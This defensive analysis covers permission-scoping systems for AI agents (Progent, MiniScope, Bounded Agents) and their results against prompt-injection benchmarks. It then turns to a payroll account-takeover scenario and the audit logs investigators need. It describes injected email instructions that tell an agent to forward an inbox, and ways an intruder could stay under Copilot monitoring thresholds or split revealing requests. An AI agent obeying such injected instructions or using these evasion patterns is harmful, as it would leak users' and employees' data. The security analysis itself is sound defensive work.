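*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that writes a set of rules for each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model reads the request and writes a first rule, which allows the agent only to search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's own chat account. The model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to the chat, then restricts posting to that account. If one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the software blocks the message because no rule allows it.

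The attacker might fool the model into proposing a rule that does allow it. To guard against this, a solver (a program that checks logical statements exactly) compares each new set of rules with the old one. Changes that narrow the agent's access take effect automatically, and changes that widen it need approval. Only 6% of changes in the tests widened access.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The approver in this test accepted every request for wider access, so the result didn't depend on a careful human. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded less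 often, 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permissions that services such as Gmail already offer. The agent submits a plan, and a solver finds the set of permissions that covers every step with the lowest total weight, where a permission has more weight if it allows more functions. The user then chooses whether to grant the set once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and discards the session's permissions when the session ends.

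Choosing an agent's permissions is hard because more than one permission may allow the same function, as is true of 24 of the 37 functions in Google Calendar. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether several sets of permissions could tie for covering the fewest functions. Counting functions is also a crude measure of danger, because a permission to delete mail could rank as safer than one that covers ten harmless settings.

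Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope's choices with those of language models, which granted up to 2.19 times as many functions on average. They didn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stops. They also checked the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude use for outside services and found six that requested more permission than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, offered only tools for reading mail but requested permission to change and delete it. A thief who copied the token could use that extra permission, but someone typing requests to the agent couldn't, since the agent had no tool for it.

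| System | Attack in the test | Successful attacks | Cost to useful work | Tested a hijacked user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Instructions hidden in data | 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo; 70.3% to 3.9% on a second collection | Little or none | No |
| Bounded Agents | Attacker's action inserted after the agent's first step | Data theft on AgentDojo from 75–100% to 0% | Task success 8.6 or 13.9 points lower, depending on the setting | No |
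| MiniScope | None | Not measured | 1–6% slower; approval needed for 18–60% of simulated requests | No |

### A new task brings new access

Progent's threat model assumes that the user is honest and that the user's request is always harmless. Zhu and colleagues also trust the user to decide which permissions to grant. These assumptions are sensible for research on prompt injection, but they are false in a takeover. If an intruder asked Maria's agent to collect every employee's bank details, Progent would write rules that allow that task. MiniScope would work out the minimum permissions for the theft and ask the intruder to approve them, unless Maria had already clicked "Always allow" for payroll.

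In *Bounded Agents*, whoever starts the session declares its purpose, so an intruder who starts one would declare its purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises a milder form of the problem, in which a manipulated request may get more access than the user intended.

An intruder can't get around limits that the company sets in advance by giving the agent a new task. Progent lets an organisation write fixed rules that apply to every task, and rules written for a particular request can't override them. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, combines permissions chosen for each task with a ceiling for each job role and a list of forbidden combinations. If a payroll clerk's role doesn't include exporting the whole staff list, an intruder who requests the export as a new task will be refused. But the ceiling only helps if it excludes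 what the intruder wants, and much of what an intruder would want from a payroll clerk is ordinary payroll work, which the role has to allow.

### What one takeover of Maria's account would yield

Suppose the company replaces the agent's permanent access to Maria's five systems with a new credential for each task. Each credential covers at most two systems and expires after 30 minutes. When the attacker gets in, the agent is answering questions about payslips, so it has access to email and payroll.

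The company might also add two fixed limits, so that nobody can retrieve more than 20 payroll records a day in Maria's name and her agent can get only filing deadlines from the pension site.

| The agent's access | A thief copies its current tokens | An intruder logs in as Maria and uses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | All five systems, until someone cancels the tokens | All five systems, searched together |
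| Per task, on request | Email and payroll, for up to 30 minutes | All five systems, two at a time |
| Per task, with fixed limits | Email and up to 20 payroll records, for up to 30 minutes | Email, files and chat, two at a time; 20 payroll records a day; pension deadlines |

Separate credentials for each task greatly reduce what an attacker gets from a stolen token, but they barely slow an intruder who has logged in as the user unless the company also adds fixed limits. At a company with 1,000 employees, a limit of 20 payroll records a day would mean the intruder needed 50 days to collect them all. An intruder who went unnoticed for 14 days, the median in Mandiant's investigations, would get 280 records, while one with an unrestricted agent might get all 1,000 in minutes.

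The payroll system itself has to enforce the limit and count Maria's own requests along with her agent's. Otherwise the intruder can close the agent and export the records by hand. Maria still has to pay 1,000 people at the end of the month, so the company would need a payroll run that sends the payments without showing their bank details.

The intruder can still use her email, files and chat. The company could limit those too, but it is much harder to predict which documents a payroll clerk will need, and a limit that often blocks real work probably won't last.

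### What investigators need

After a takeover, the company has to find out what the intruder learned. In June 2026 Microsoft published a playbook for investigating activity in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI services. Under the playbook, investigators first establish who used the system, when, and which service was involved. They then look at what the system opened, and after that at alerts, so they can judge each alert against everything else that happened.

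Microsoft's audit logs "do not store full prompt and response text", according to the company's playbook as quoted in TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. Investigators have to get the text from separate Microsoft tools, one for legal searches and one for monitoring how AI systems use data. However, a Microsoft community post lists prompt content among the things the audit log records. The playbook is probably the safer guide, but a company can check by looking up one of its own test prompts before it has an emergency.

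| Question | Useful record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who was using the session? | Logins, devices and recent changes to the second factor | The agent's log names Maria either way |
| What did they ask? | Full text of the requests | The company didn't keep it, or kept it somewhere else |
| What did the agent open? | Files, emails and records used for each answer | Several agents share one account, so nobody can tell which one acted |
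| What did the agent return? | Full text of the answers | A list of opened files shows only what the answer might have contained |

A record of the agent's answer, the last row, can greatly change how many people the company has to warn. If the agent searched 1,000 payroll records to answer a question about one person, the company might warn every employee if it had only the list of records, but might have to warn only one if it also had the answer. The answer would also show whether the intruder had asked for everybody's details.

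Microsoft's July guidance adds that each entry should include the agent's identity, its role and permissions at the time, the user it acted for, and an identifier that links the request to every action that followed. Without that identifier, an investigator who finds a download in the payroll log may not be able to trace it to a particular question. Microsoft warns that investigations can stall even when the logs exist if nobody decided beforehand whether the agent was acting as itself or as the user. The playbook also singles out agents that people can use without logging in, since there may be no user to name.

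Companies have to arrange most of this in advance. The playbook depends on several Microsoft security products that need their own licences, and an administrator has to set them up. According to other Microsoft guidance, standard incident procedures don't cover steps such as revoking an agent's credentials or retrieving its full history of requests and answers, so teams without a plan have to improvise them.

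### Does an agent hide the intruder?

The metadata supports Reco's claim that a theft through an agent looks like routine work. A payroll clerk's agent that opens payroll records at 11 on a Tuesday morning looks normal, and the log gives Maria's name. Microsoft's playbook treats more than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour as unusual, though it warns that heavy users and automated tasks can produce the same pattern. An intruder who needs only two well-chosen questions would stay far below that threshold. They also might not trigger an alert for attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, since a plain request for payroll data doesn't have to bypass any.

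The text of the requests is much more revealing. In the Storm-2949 case, Microsoft had to infer from the files the intruders opened that they were looking for a way into the organisation's own machines. If the intruders had asked an agent to help find one, the log might have contained that request.

So Reco's argument is strongest during the theft, when defenders have little time and mostly metadata. Afterwards, the agent may well leave better evidence than a manual search would, provided the company has kept the text. To use that evidence sooner, the company could have software read each request as it arrives, but the software, like a human reader, would have difficulty telling an intruder's requests from Maria's, since she asks about salaries too. A careful intruder could also split a revealing question into several dull ones.

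Keeping an archive of every request raises the same privacy problem as behavioural checks. The next intruder could also read Maria's old conversations to learn where the company keeps things. Storm-2949 deleted logs on the machines it controlled, so the company should keep the archive where Maria's account can neither read nor erase it.
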